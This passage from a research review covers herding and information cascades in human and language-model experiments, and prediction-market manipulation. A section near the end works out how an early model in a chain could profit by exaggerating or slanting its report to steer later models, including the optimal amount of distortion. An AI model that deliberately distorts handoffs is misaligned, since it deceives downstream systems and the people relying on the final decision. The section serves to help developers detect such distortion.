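Breaking a cascade helps later people but usually lowers the payoff of the person who does it. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments to measure how readily people follow others instead of their own signal. People should abandon their own signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1. In situations where following others paid better, people made the better choice 44 percent of the time.

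That figure was too pessimistic. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, point out that Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from how often they happened to be right in each sample. The participants knew the true accuracy, and in a small sample the estimate can differ from it by chance. To show the effect, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated the choices of imaginary players who hold correct expectations and seldom err. Under Weizsäcker's method, these players would appear to choose well only 61 percent of the time when they should follow others, compared with 88 percent when the calculation uses the true accuracy.

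With the correction, and a data set that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's, real participants chose well 60 percent of the time in those situations. Because they trusted their own signal too much, they earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have paid, compared with 93 percent where they should have followed their own signal. The bias is present in the pooled data but cost participants fairly little, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that it almost disappeared in a single large experiment with nearly 20,000 decisions.

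People can also err in the other direction. In theory, a little extra information should break a cascade. Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *Fragility of Information Cascades*, let a better-informed group watch an ordinary sequence. These observers' signals were right four times in five, so each was worth two ordinary signals. The observers should therefore have followed their own signal against any cascade, but they broke fewer than 35 percent of the cascades they should have broken.

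Koessler and colleagues also had some participants state their beliefs and paid them by a quadratic score. Confidence kept rising as more people gave the same answer, even after a cascade should have begun. Some increase is reasonable if earlier people sometimes followed their own signals. But at the error rates in the launch example, it would take about nine more matching answers to provide as much evidence as one more signal.

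The number of visible answers seems to matter in itself. Brown and Pevnitskaya (2024), in *Information Aggregation in Directed Networks*, varied which earlier choices people could see. About 85 percent of choices were consistent with correct reasoning, and most errors came from copying too much. When the evidence was evenly balanced, people tended to follow their own signal if they saw few earlier choices and to go against it if they saw many. In some sessions, people could bid for a place in the order. Those who reasoned better tended to buy the later places, so the early choices were noisier and going last was less of an advantage.

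People also misread missing answers. In Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck's *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, participants saw how many earlier people had invested but not how many had declined, and did not know their own place in the order. Someone who sees no investments should still follow a favourable signal, because they may be early. In groups of 10 and 19, people who saw no investments declined to invest more than half the time. Investments made up no more than 40 percent of choices, whereas the theory predicted almost 60 percent. An orchestrator that forwards only favourable findings would put a forecaster in a similar position.

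### Waiting is more common than bluffing

Nobody in these experiments could gain by misleading the next person. Traders in markets with repeated trades can, at least when their evidence is complementary, like the filter and fan tests. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested the prediction in laboratory markets that used a market scoring rule. They varied whether the traders' evidence was complementary and whether trades followed a fixed order.

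When people traded in a fixed order, complementary evidence slowed the market and led to more delayed trading, as the theory predicts. It did not lead to more bluffing. When people could trade whenever they liked, neither prediction held, and the final estimates were less accurate than with a fixed order.

Waiting was also Alice's best choice against a suspicious Bob, which makes the absence of extra bluffing less surprising. The experiment therefore supports the theory's prediction about withholding information more than its prediction about false reports.

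### Traders who are paid to mislead

Traders have a stronger reason to distort a price if they have an outside stake in it. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in 2006 with an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount that it would not pay, and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to identify the correct amount. In some sessions, the experimenters also paid certain traders more if the median price was higher. These traders made higher offers, but prices were no less accurate. The other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to move the price and changed the prices at which they were willing to trade.

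Oprea and colleagues (2007) then added observers who watched the market and guessed the asset's value. The manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value unrelated to the true value. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were as accurate as before.

In both experiments, manipulators still bore their trading losses. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed that restraint. Their manipulators knew the true value, had plenty of cash and earned money only when observers bet on the wrong outcome. They destroyed the market's ability to inform the observers. The design deliberately favoured the manipulators, and each version of the market ran with only one group of traders. The result therefore shows that such an attack can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

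The manipulators mainly distorted completed trades. The unfilled offers to buy and sell still contained useful information, so an observer who looked beyond the latest price could have done better. In a chain of models, passing on the underlying evidence along with the estimate at each handoff could provide similar protection.

### How long a false price lasts

People have tried to manipulate real markets for more than a century. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) examined betting on American elections, where a higher price can make a candidate look stronger. They studied Wall Street betting between 1880 and 1944, two attacks on the online market TradeSports in 2004, and random bets that they placed themselves on the Iowa Electronic Market in 2000.

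The most dramatic attack came on October 15, 2004, when one trader's sales drove the price of a bet on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes later, the effect was no longer statistically detectable. Buying the shares back immediately would have cost the trader more than a tenth of the investment. But if the aim was publicity, a distortion of a few minutes was enough. The trade used only about $20,000 and won wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost about $200,000.

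By contrast, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) found in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that price manipulation can have lasting effects. They ran an experiment on 817 markets at Manifold, a site where people then traded mainly for status and to win money for charity. In each market, they randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five or left it alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

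| Market | Initial change | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street, 1880–1944 | Varied | Days |
| Iowa, 2000 | Large changes from bets worth 2% of all trading | Usually a few hours |
| TradeSports, September 2004 | 13 points | About 45 minutes after the attack |
| TradeSports, October 2004 | 44 points | About 3 minutes after the attack |
| Manifold | 5 points | Partly faded, still visible after 60 days |

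The results differ partly because of what the researchers could measure. A single market doesn't show what the price would have been without the attack, so a small lasting effect is hard to separate from ordinary movement. Researchers can detect such an effect across hundreds of randomly chosen markets. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that a small change may last because the new price still looks plausible. By contrast, few traders in 2004 would have believed that Bush's chances had collapsed within three minutes.

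The manipulated price changes on Manifold faded more in markets that had more traders, more activity, or odds on the same question at another site. Traders correct a price when they have their own reason to think it is wrong, but if they have little other information, they may treat the manipulated price as evidence.

### What analysts' forecasts show

Financial analysts publish earnings forecasts one after another and can see what others have said. In 2000, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts, even after accounting for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. In the same year, Ivo Welch found that analysts' buy and sell recommendations tended to follow the prevailing consensus, and that this tendency was no stronger when the consensus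 turned out to be right.

Honest forecasts also cluster, so clustering alone doesn't show herding. Analysts read the same company reports, and a good forecaster gives weight to what others have found. In the earlier sales example, the honest forecast was 60,000, halfway between the consensus of 50,000 and the 70,000 suggested by the forecaster's own evidence. Someone who saw only the published numbers could mistake that adjustment for timidity. Shared forecast errors don't show herding either, since an unexpected recession would make everyone too optimistic at once.

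Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati devised a test in 2006 that avoids much of this problem. An honest forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low, whether it lies above or below the consensus. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about sales follows a bell curve centred on 60,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000. A forecaster who herds and says 55,000 will be too high 31 percent of the time, while one who exaggerates and says 65,000 will be too high 69 percent of the time.

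The test averages the share of above-consensus forecasts that prove too high and the share of below-consensus forecasts that prove too low. An average of one-half indicates honesty, a lower one herding, and a higher one exaggeration. A recession raises the first share but lowers the second, so it has little effect on the average. General optimism among analysts cancels out in the same way.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati found that analysts exaggerated, moving further from the consensus than their evidence justified, in the direction of their own information. This does not necessarily contradict the finding on inexperienced analysts, who might exaggerate less than their seniors without herding in absolute terms. But it shows that closeness to the consensus is poor evidence that someone is suppressing what they know.

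The test measures the analysts' bias but doesn't identify its cause. They may have exaggerated to stand out, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasting contest predicts. They may also have overrated their own evidence, as many participants in the cascade experiments did even though they had nobody to impress. Published forecasts and outcomes aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so a researcher would need private forecasts or a change in the analysts' incentives.

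### What could carry over to models

The self-correction of cascades depends most clearly on human noise. A model that always gives its most probable output tends to respond the same way to the same handoff, so it may never break a cascade by accident. Developers can make outputs more random, but breaks inform later stages only if they are more common when a model's own evidence disagrees with the earlier answers. If they are equally common either way, they only add errors.

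Market prices recover from distortion because traders can make money by correcting them. In a fixed sequence, only the later stages can correct a distorted estimate, and they need evidence of their own to recognize the distortion. A three-model launch chain is therefore more like a Manifold market with little trading than a presidential betting market in the month before an election. A distortion is most likely to survive in the chain if it is small and plausible.

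Hanson, Oprea and Porter's result depended on money and also on traders knowing which way the manipulators were biased. The same protection might work in a chain if later models have information about the earlier models' incentives and adjust for them correctly. A model that is instructed to secure a particular decision and isn't scored on accuracy may be more like the manipulators in Deck and colleagues' study, who bore no trading losses.

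Career concerns apply to AI models only where a developer creates similar incentives, for instance by keeping the models that stand out or those that agree with their peers. Fear of dismissal can't explain the behavior of a model whose training and instructions don't reward being kept. The test used on analysts' forecasts, however, requires no assumption about motives. A developer with a long record of sales forecasts from a chain could compare each model's report with the estimate it received and the eventual outcome, to see whether the model tends to adjust the estimate too little or too much.

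## Experiments on whether language models follow earlier answers

Language models follow earlier answers far more than people do in some experiments and almost never in others. The models in these experiments couldn't gain by influencing later ones, so any copying was herding rather than strategy. But a model that does have something to gain could exploit herding, because later models will repeat what it reports.

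### Songs with visible counts

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which people sampled 48 unfamiliar songs online and downloaded the ones they liked. The researchers ran eight separate copies of this market in which people could see how often others had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. In another copy, people saw no counts. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with the songs in random order and once with the most downloaded songs at the top.

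Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned a song's popularity in training, and gave the models only titles and lyrics. Each agent was one run of a model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It read the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

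Each model had one world of 1,440 agents without counts and 16 worlds of 720 agents with counts. Eight of the 16 listed the titles in random order (weak influence), and the other eight listed the most recommended titles first (strong influence). The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

The world without counts shows what a model's agents prefer when they can't see one another's choices. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the other worlds departed from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following quantity over all songs:

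p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations with counts visible, and q is its share without them. The total is zero if the shares match. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the Music Lab participants under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

Those multiples overstate the change in the shares themselves. If two songs would split the recommendations evenly without counts, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and an 80–20 split gives 0.19. The second split is three times as far from even as the first, but its divergence is more than nine times as large. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as much.

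Visible counts also made the results less predictable. Hashemi and colleagues randomly split a model's agents from the world without counts into two halves, and both halves favoured nearly the same songs. With counts, a song could succeed in one world and fail in another, even though the model, songs and instructions were the same. Under weak influence, all 13 models were less predictable than people. Under strong influence, ten models were less predictable than people, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable.

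### The first 30 agents

Much of this unpredictability came from the earliest choices. Hashemi and colleagues compared the recommendations of the first 30 agents in each world, about 4 percent of the total, with those of all later agents. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the model's independent preferences did for all 13 models. Under weak influence, this was true for every model except GPT-5. Among people, it was true only under strong influence.

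The table gives the correlations under strong influence, where 1 is a perfect match. The score comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general problem-solving and work as an agent. An asterisk marks a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Population | Intelligence score | Match with choices made without counts | Match between first 30 and later agents |
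|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6* | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash* | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5* | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1* | 19 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano* | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
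| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Later agents running the weakest model reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and that ranking was largely unrelated to the choices the model made on its own.

People tended to recover from a misleading start. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with download counts, downloads in the second half were closer to independent preferences than those in the first half. With models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The models might still have recovered over a longer sequence.

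Human cascades break partly because people make errors, so a more predictable model might herd more. Hashemi and colleagues tested this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1.0 to 0.7 in the eight non-reasoning models. Average divergence rose as expected, but only slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, and it rose in seven of the eight models. The researchers didn't test a temperature of zero.

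### Stronger models herded less

More capable models generally stayed closer to their independent preferences. The rank correlation between intelligence score and divergence from those preferences was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Non-reasoning models diverged 3.2 times as far as reasoning models under strong influence and 2.4 times as far under weak influence.

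With only 13 models, it is hard to tell which aspect of capability matters. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have similar scores, but R1, the reasoning model, kept much closer to its independent choices. But GPT-5 nano, also a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o, which is not one. The stronger models also did not reliably correct a bad start.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the 13 models, but newer models have since overtaken it. Hashemi and colleagues expect further progress to reduce herding on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks, direct persuasion between models or rewards for agreement could increase it. The agents in their experiment exchanged no messages and had no incentive to conform.

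### How far the comparison with people goes

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a rough benchmark because the two experiments differed. People listened to songs and downloaded them for themselves, while the models read lyrics and recommended songs to others. People also chose how many songs to sample, and in the weak-influence version they saw a grid instead of a list. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. A fair comparison would require people to do the same task as the models.

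People tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most of the models did not. Some of the apparent herding in the ranked Music Lab worlds may therefore have been a preference for whatever came first, which would have made people look more susceptible than they were. Comparing the models with each other avoids these problems, since all 13 had the same task.

The task also has no correct answer, unlike forecasting, where ignoring good evidence makes the forecast worse. A model that recommends a popular song has not necessarily made a mistake, because it was asked what it would recommend to others, and popularity is some guide to what others like.

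### A trading game with stated odds

In 2009 Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published an experiment in which herding could be a clear mistake. The 32 participants, who worked for financial institutions in London, traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. They saw the price and all earlier trades, and received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time. They had to say what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader who gave the same answer to both, such as "buy", was ignoring the signal.

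The price started at 50. In the simplest version, it moved after each trade to reflect everything the trade revealed, so traders always did best by following their own signals. The professionals still chose to buy regardless of their signal, or to sell regardless, in 19 percent of decisions.

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave the game to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. On average, the models made such choices in 9 percent of decisions. All of these choices went against the majority of earlier trades, so none was herding. (Hansen and Lee's 2025 draft of the same paper, which covered three models, put such choices at 0 to 5 percent across versions of the game. The current range is 0 to 9 percent.)

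The models' written explanations suggest why. Most models valued the asset from the signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one round, the price had fallen to about 16 after four sales and one purchase. An agent explained that it would buy even after a bad signal because 16 was less than 30. It did not consider that the sales were evidence that the asset was worthless.

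In another version, ignoring earlier trades was costly. The market maker, which sets the price, treated the traders as unlikely to have any information, so it moved the price too little after each trade. The trading history therefore contained evidence that the price did not reflect. For example, after four purchases and one sale, the price was only 62. A trader who used the history correctly would have valued the asset at 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, and would have bought in either case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again valued it at 70 and 30, and said it would sell after a bad signal.

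The models never followed the earlier trades in this version, although doing so was the best choice in 37 percent of their decisions. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, the average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Even then, the models herded in only 47 percent of decisions, although it was the best choice in 82 percent. Without such help, the professionals did little better than the models had. They herded in about 6 percent of decisions, a third of them at the wrong time.

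So the models avoided herding because they neglected evidence, not because they judged well when to follow others. Their independence also depended on wording. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision and Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before.

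### Why the song and trading results differ

Prices don't explain why models herded less in the trading game than on the songs. A price can absorb the evidence in earlier trades and leave no reason to herd, but Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed at 50, which is close to the original cascade theory. The models still followed their own signals in more than 99 percent of decisions, although following earlier trades would have been better about a third of the time. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference either. Weaker models herded more on the songs, so the older models in the trading game should have herded more.

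The strength of a model's own evidence is a better explanation. In the trading game, a model had a signal with a known accuracy of 70 percent. In the song experiment, a model had to choose among 48 titles before reading any lyrics, with little reason to prefer one to another.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports a test of nine models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Each model received one private clue and the opinions of a few advisers, then chose between two answers and stated its confidence. The instructions gave the accuracy of the clue and of the advisers. The analysis estimated the weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 is correct, a lower weight means the models relied too little on the evidence, and a higher weight means they relied on it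 too much.

| Task | Accuracy of clue and advisers | Weight on own clue | Weight on a human adviser | Weight on an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal case | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical diagnosis | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the evidence was weakest, the models gave an adviser nearly twice the weight of their own clue. If the clue in a legal case points to acquittal and an equally reliable adviser expects a conviction, the probability of acquittal should be 50 percent. With the estimated weights, it is 46 percent, a small error that can decide the verdict. When clue and advice cancelled out, the models sided with their own clue 40 percent of the time in the legal task, compared with 61 percent in the investment task.

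Each level of accuracy appeared in only one story, so the legal setting itself might have made the models more deferential. Accuracy also cannot be the whole explanation. The investment clues were as reliable as the signals in the trading game, but the models gave advisers a weight of 0.71 in the investment story and behaved as though the weight were close to zero in the trading game.

The remaining difference may be how easily a model can use the earlier answers. The investment task stated each adviser's accuracy. In the trading game, a model had to infer what earlier traders probably knew from their actions, although the price offered a simpler comparison. A song's count requires no such inference. Hansen and Lee also asked for a decision for each possible signal, which may have encouraged the models to base their decisions on the signal.

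Small tendencies could also grow more in the song experiment than in the trading game. An agent could recommend only the songs it had picked from the list, so popularity affected both which lyrics it read and what it thought of them. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Each world also had 720 agents, while a trading round had eight turns. However, length alone doesn't produce herding, since the models in the trading game still did not herd when Hansen and Lee extended the rounds to 20 turns.

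A product forecast shares features with both experiments. The forecaster in the launch chain may receive an explicit probability from the analyst, but it seldom has information about how reliable that probability is, and its own evidence may be weak. These results suggest that it would rely on the analyst most when its own evidence is weakest.

### What makes a model change its answer

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) looked more closely at a model's confidence in its own answer. They gave GPT-4o mini multiple-choice questions on facts and opinions and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then told it another agent's answer and checked whether it changed its own answer.

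The model was most likely to change its answer when it had low confidence in that answer and had already assigned a relatively high probability to the other agent's answer. It changed its answer 48 percent of the time when the other agent gave the model's second choice, and 29 percent of the time when the other agent gave the option the model had rated least likely. Cho and colleagues call the probability that the model assigned to the other agent's answer "perceived confidence", although it does not measure how confident the other agent sounded. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-4.1 generally showed the same pattern.

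How often the model changed its answer depended heavily on the type of question. When the other agent gave its second choice, the model changed its answer 58 percent of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but 9 percent of the time on the easier ARC-Challenge. The changes lowered its overall accuracy on some of the factual tests.

The other agent's supposed status had a smaller effect. The model changed its answer 51 percent of the time if the other agent had a graduate degree and 46 percent if it had only a high school diploma. It changed its answer 55 percent of the time if the other agent was an expert in the subject of the question and 48 percent if it was an expert in something else.

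When several agents had answered a factual question, the model changed its mind 30 percent of the time if it saw their reasons and about 21 percent of the time if it saw only their answers. It was also more likely to change its answer if the answers that disagreed with it came first. Telling the model to "be agreeable" or "be stubborn" made almost no difference.

Following others can help as well as harm. Cho and colleagues had groups of five agents answer difficult factual questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. They counted a group as correct only if all five agents ended with the right answer. When agents saw their peers' reasons, saw disagreeing answers first and read that their peers were graduates, they changed their answers 63 percent of the time, and 29 percent of groups were correct. When all three conditions were reversed, the figures were 36 and 16 percent.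 The improvement doesn't show that herding itself helped, because the reasons may have contained information that the answers alone lacked.

Remedies that make a model resist bad answers often make it resist good ones too. Hussain and Nielbo found this trade-off in most of the remedies they tried in a 2026 study of 23 models, cited by Hashemi and colleagues. Reasoning helped models resist bad answers and accept good ones on questions they could work out themselves, but the trade-off remained on harder science questions and on simple factual ones. Telling a forecaster to distrust the analyst may therefore make it ignore some of the analyst's useful evidence.

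### When the software does the herding

Jain and Krishnamurthy's sequential estimators provide little evidence about how language models treat earlier answers, because a separate component weighs those answers by formula. In the product-review version, the language model only reads one review at a time and answers four yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it mentions a defect.

Jain and Krishnamurthy used Mixtral, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o to read the text. In 80-step simulations on hate speech, they examined how the shared probability stops moving once a cascade begins. A better language model would extract better evidence from each review, but the cascade would still occur. The same would be true of any chain where ordinary software combines the models' answers and passes on only a verdict.

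### Whether larger models correct each other less

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue that larger models make herding worse. In their test, one model plays four roles in turn: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. Each role decides whether to approve a loan after reading the decisions and reasons of the roles before it. The researchers used 5,760 invented applications and varied the order of the roles. The detailed results cover Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters.

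Bajaj and colleagues report that with small models, the roles agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected about 20 percent of errors. With large models, the roles agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent of errors.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that the later roles copied, because four roles played by the same model share the same training and may make the same mistake separately. Bajaj and colleagues do not report what each role decided without reading the others, which they would need to show to rule this out.

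The paper's other figures, however, do suggest real copying. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of loans approved ranged from 71.5 to 93.2 percent depending on the order of the roles. The first role has no earlier answer to follow, so if later roles almost always agree with it, the final approval rate must be close to the rate that role would produce alone. Some roles working alone would therefore approve about 22 percentage points more loans than others, and they would disagree on at least a fifth of the applications. Nearly all of that disagreement disappeared in the chain. This supports the claim that large models copied, but it contradicts the paper's statement that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each works alone.

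The results from Bajaj and colleagues give less support to the claim that larger models make a chain less reliable. With the 3B model, approval ranged from 36 to 95 percent depending on the order, a spread of 59 points. With the two larger models, the spread was about 21 or 22 points, almost two-thirds smaller, although the researchers write that sensitivity to order does not shrink as models grow.

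Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less, the opposite of what Bajaj and colleagues found. They tested more models and directly measured what each preferred independently. They also cite earlier work in which larger or reasoning-focused models conformed less. But size and capability are different, and in the Gemma 3 family the 12B model stayed closer to its independent choices than either the 4B or the 27B model. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o did much better than GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini, respectively. Bajaj and colleagues tested only older models without extended reasoning, so their result may not apply to reasoning models.

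The reasons that models read could also affect whether they follow earlier answers. Each role in the loan chain read the earlier roles' reasons, whereas a song's count contains no argument. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that larger models write more persuasive reasons, which would make later roles more likely to agree. Cho and colleagues' results make this plausible, since reasons changed more answers than bare opinions did. But Bajaj and colleagues used the same model for every role in a run, so they could not tell how much of the agreement came from more persuasive writers and how much from more deferential readers. Pairing a large writer with a small reader, and the reverse, would separate the two effects.

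For recent models, the song experiment is the better evidence that capability reduces herding. But the loan test is closer to an ordinary chain, so it would be unsafe to assume that a strong model will challenge a well-argued handoff.

### Why herding makes distortion pay

A report is worth distorting only if it affects what happens later. Suppose an analyst model raises its estimate by d above its private belief, and later stages carry a fraction w of the increase through to the final estimate. Let s be the value to the analyst of each unit on the final estimate, and η the weight on its Brier score. If later stages don't suspect the exaggeration, the analyst's expected net gain is

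s × w × d − η × d²

This is highest at

d = s × w ÷ (2η)

If s is 0.2, η is 1 and later stages copy an analyst's reports in full, the analyst does best by exaggerating by 10 percentage points. If only half of the exaggeration survives, the best amount is 5 points and the net gain is a quarter as large. An early stage gains the most from exaggerating when later stages herd. Several stages in a row that rely on their own evidence can reduce a distortion to almost nothing.

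Verdicts can make the effect larger. In the cascade example, each signal is right two times in three. Suppose the first stage has an unfavourable signal, but its goal is for the launch to go ahead. If it honestly answers "unlikely", a long chain will settle on "likely" 22 percent of the time. If it answers "likely" instead, and later stages treat the answer as honest, the figure rises to 62 percent. In a majority vote of 11 models that cannot see one another's answers, a single false vote would change the result only 14 percent of the time.

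The song experiment suggests that an early group could have a large influence in practice. The first 30 agents had no plan to promote any song, yet in several models their choices almost completely predicted what the next 690 recommended. A model trying to promote a song would gain far more from a few early recommendations than from the same number near the end.

Cho and colleagues' results also indicate that a false answer is more persuasive if the next model already considers it plausible, and more persuasive still if it comes with reasons. The effect of plausibility fits the finding that small price manipulations on Manifold could last for months. A model could also influence the next stage through wording alone, without stating anything false. Bajaj and colleagues found that mildly hedged phrases, such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", raised loan refusals by 23 percent compared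 with neutral descriptions of the same data.

This kind of distortion gains little when later models neglect earlier answers, as most did in the trading game. But such models also fail to use the evidence in honest answers, so making every stage ignore the others would remove much of the point of a chain. A developer can estimate w by changing an early estimate by a known amount while keeping the evidence fixed, then measuring what fraction of the change reaches the final answer. The higher the fraction, the more reason there is to check whether the early stages have a stake in the decision.

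## Experiments on handoffs between models with no motive to mislead

An estimate can get worse along a chain even if every model is trying to help. A model may misread the evidence, leave out something important or misunderstand what an earlier model wrote. Anyone looking for strategic distortion needs to know how large these errors are, because a distorted estimate can be recognized only if it differs from what honest models would have produced.

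### Five designs on the same questions

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared a fixed sequence with four other ways of connecting models. They used the same model, tools and length limit for each answer, so that no design had better information than another. The 100 Polymarket questions covered six subjects, from sports to geopolitics, and their outcomes became known after the model's training data ended. The models couldn't search the web, but they could see the market price and its history up to about a day before the outcome.

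| Design | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Forced consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |
| Market price alone | 0.152 | – | – | – |

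The middle columns come from a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.249 because 53 percent of the events happened (0.53 × 0.47). Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't.

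Suppose a forecaster gives half of a set of launches a 0.9 probability of success and the other half 0.1, and 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second succeed. Uncertainty is 0.25, calibration error is 0.1², or 0.01, and discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17. Someone who said 0.5 every time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.25, because those forecasts have zero discrimination.

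The fixed sequence did slightly better than the independent ensemble because it was better calibrated. The two discriminated about equally well. A developer can often correct poor calibration by adjusting the final numbers, but this can't separate two events that received the same forecast. Forced consensus had the worst calibration and the worst discrimination.

None of these differences is firmly established. The smallest p-value for any pair of designs was 0.075, above the usual threshold of 0.05 even before correcting for the ten comparisons. Resampling the questions gave some evidence that forced consensus was worse than three of the other designs, but that result was not significant after correction. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that, if the observed differences are real, it would take about 500 questions to confirm that forced consensus is worse. Most other comparisons would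 need between 1,100 and 2,500 questions, and distinguishing the ensemble from the orchestrator would need more than a million.

The results suggest that a chain of honest models need not make an estimate much less accurate on average. But a model that copied the market price would have scored 0.152, so no design improved on the price, which all of them already had. The test also didn't include a single model working alone, so it can't show whether dividing the work helped. The sequence cost more than three times as much as the ensemble for a difference that may be due to chance.

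The averages also hide some large errors. When asked whether the Buffalo Bills would win a football game by more than seven points, the other four designs had no useful evidence and gave a probability of 0.50. The sequence gave 0.25, and the Bills won by more than seven. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that once earlier stages have written an analysis, the last stage tends to commit to a view, even if the analysis contains no real evidence.

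Four designs gave probabilities between 0.83 and 0.87 that Renate Reinsve would receive a best actress nomination, and forced consensus gave 0.35. She was nominated. On a question about the price of oil, the sequence gave a probability of 0.85 and the debate gave 0.12 for an event that happened. Both were among the three questions with the most disagreement, so they aren't typical. But someone who saw only the 0.35 or the 0.12 might suspect that a model had pushed for a particular answer, even though none had a reason to.

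### Why extra stages cannot add evidence

A theorem helps explain why no design beat the market price by reprocessing it. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that a network of models can't do better on average than one ideal reader who has all the network's evidence and reasons perfectly.

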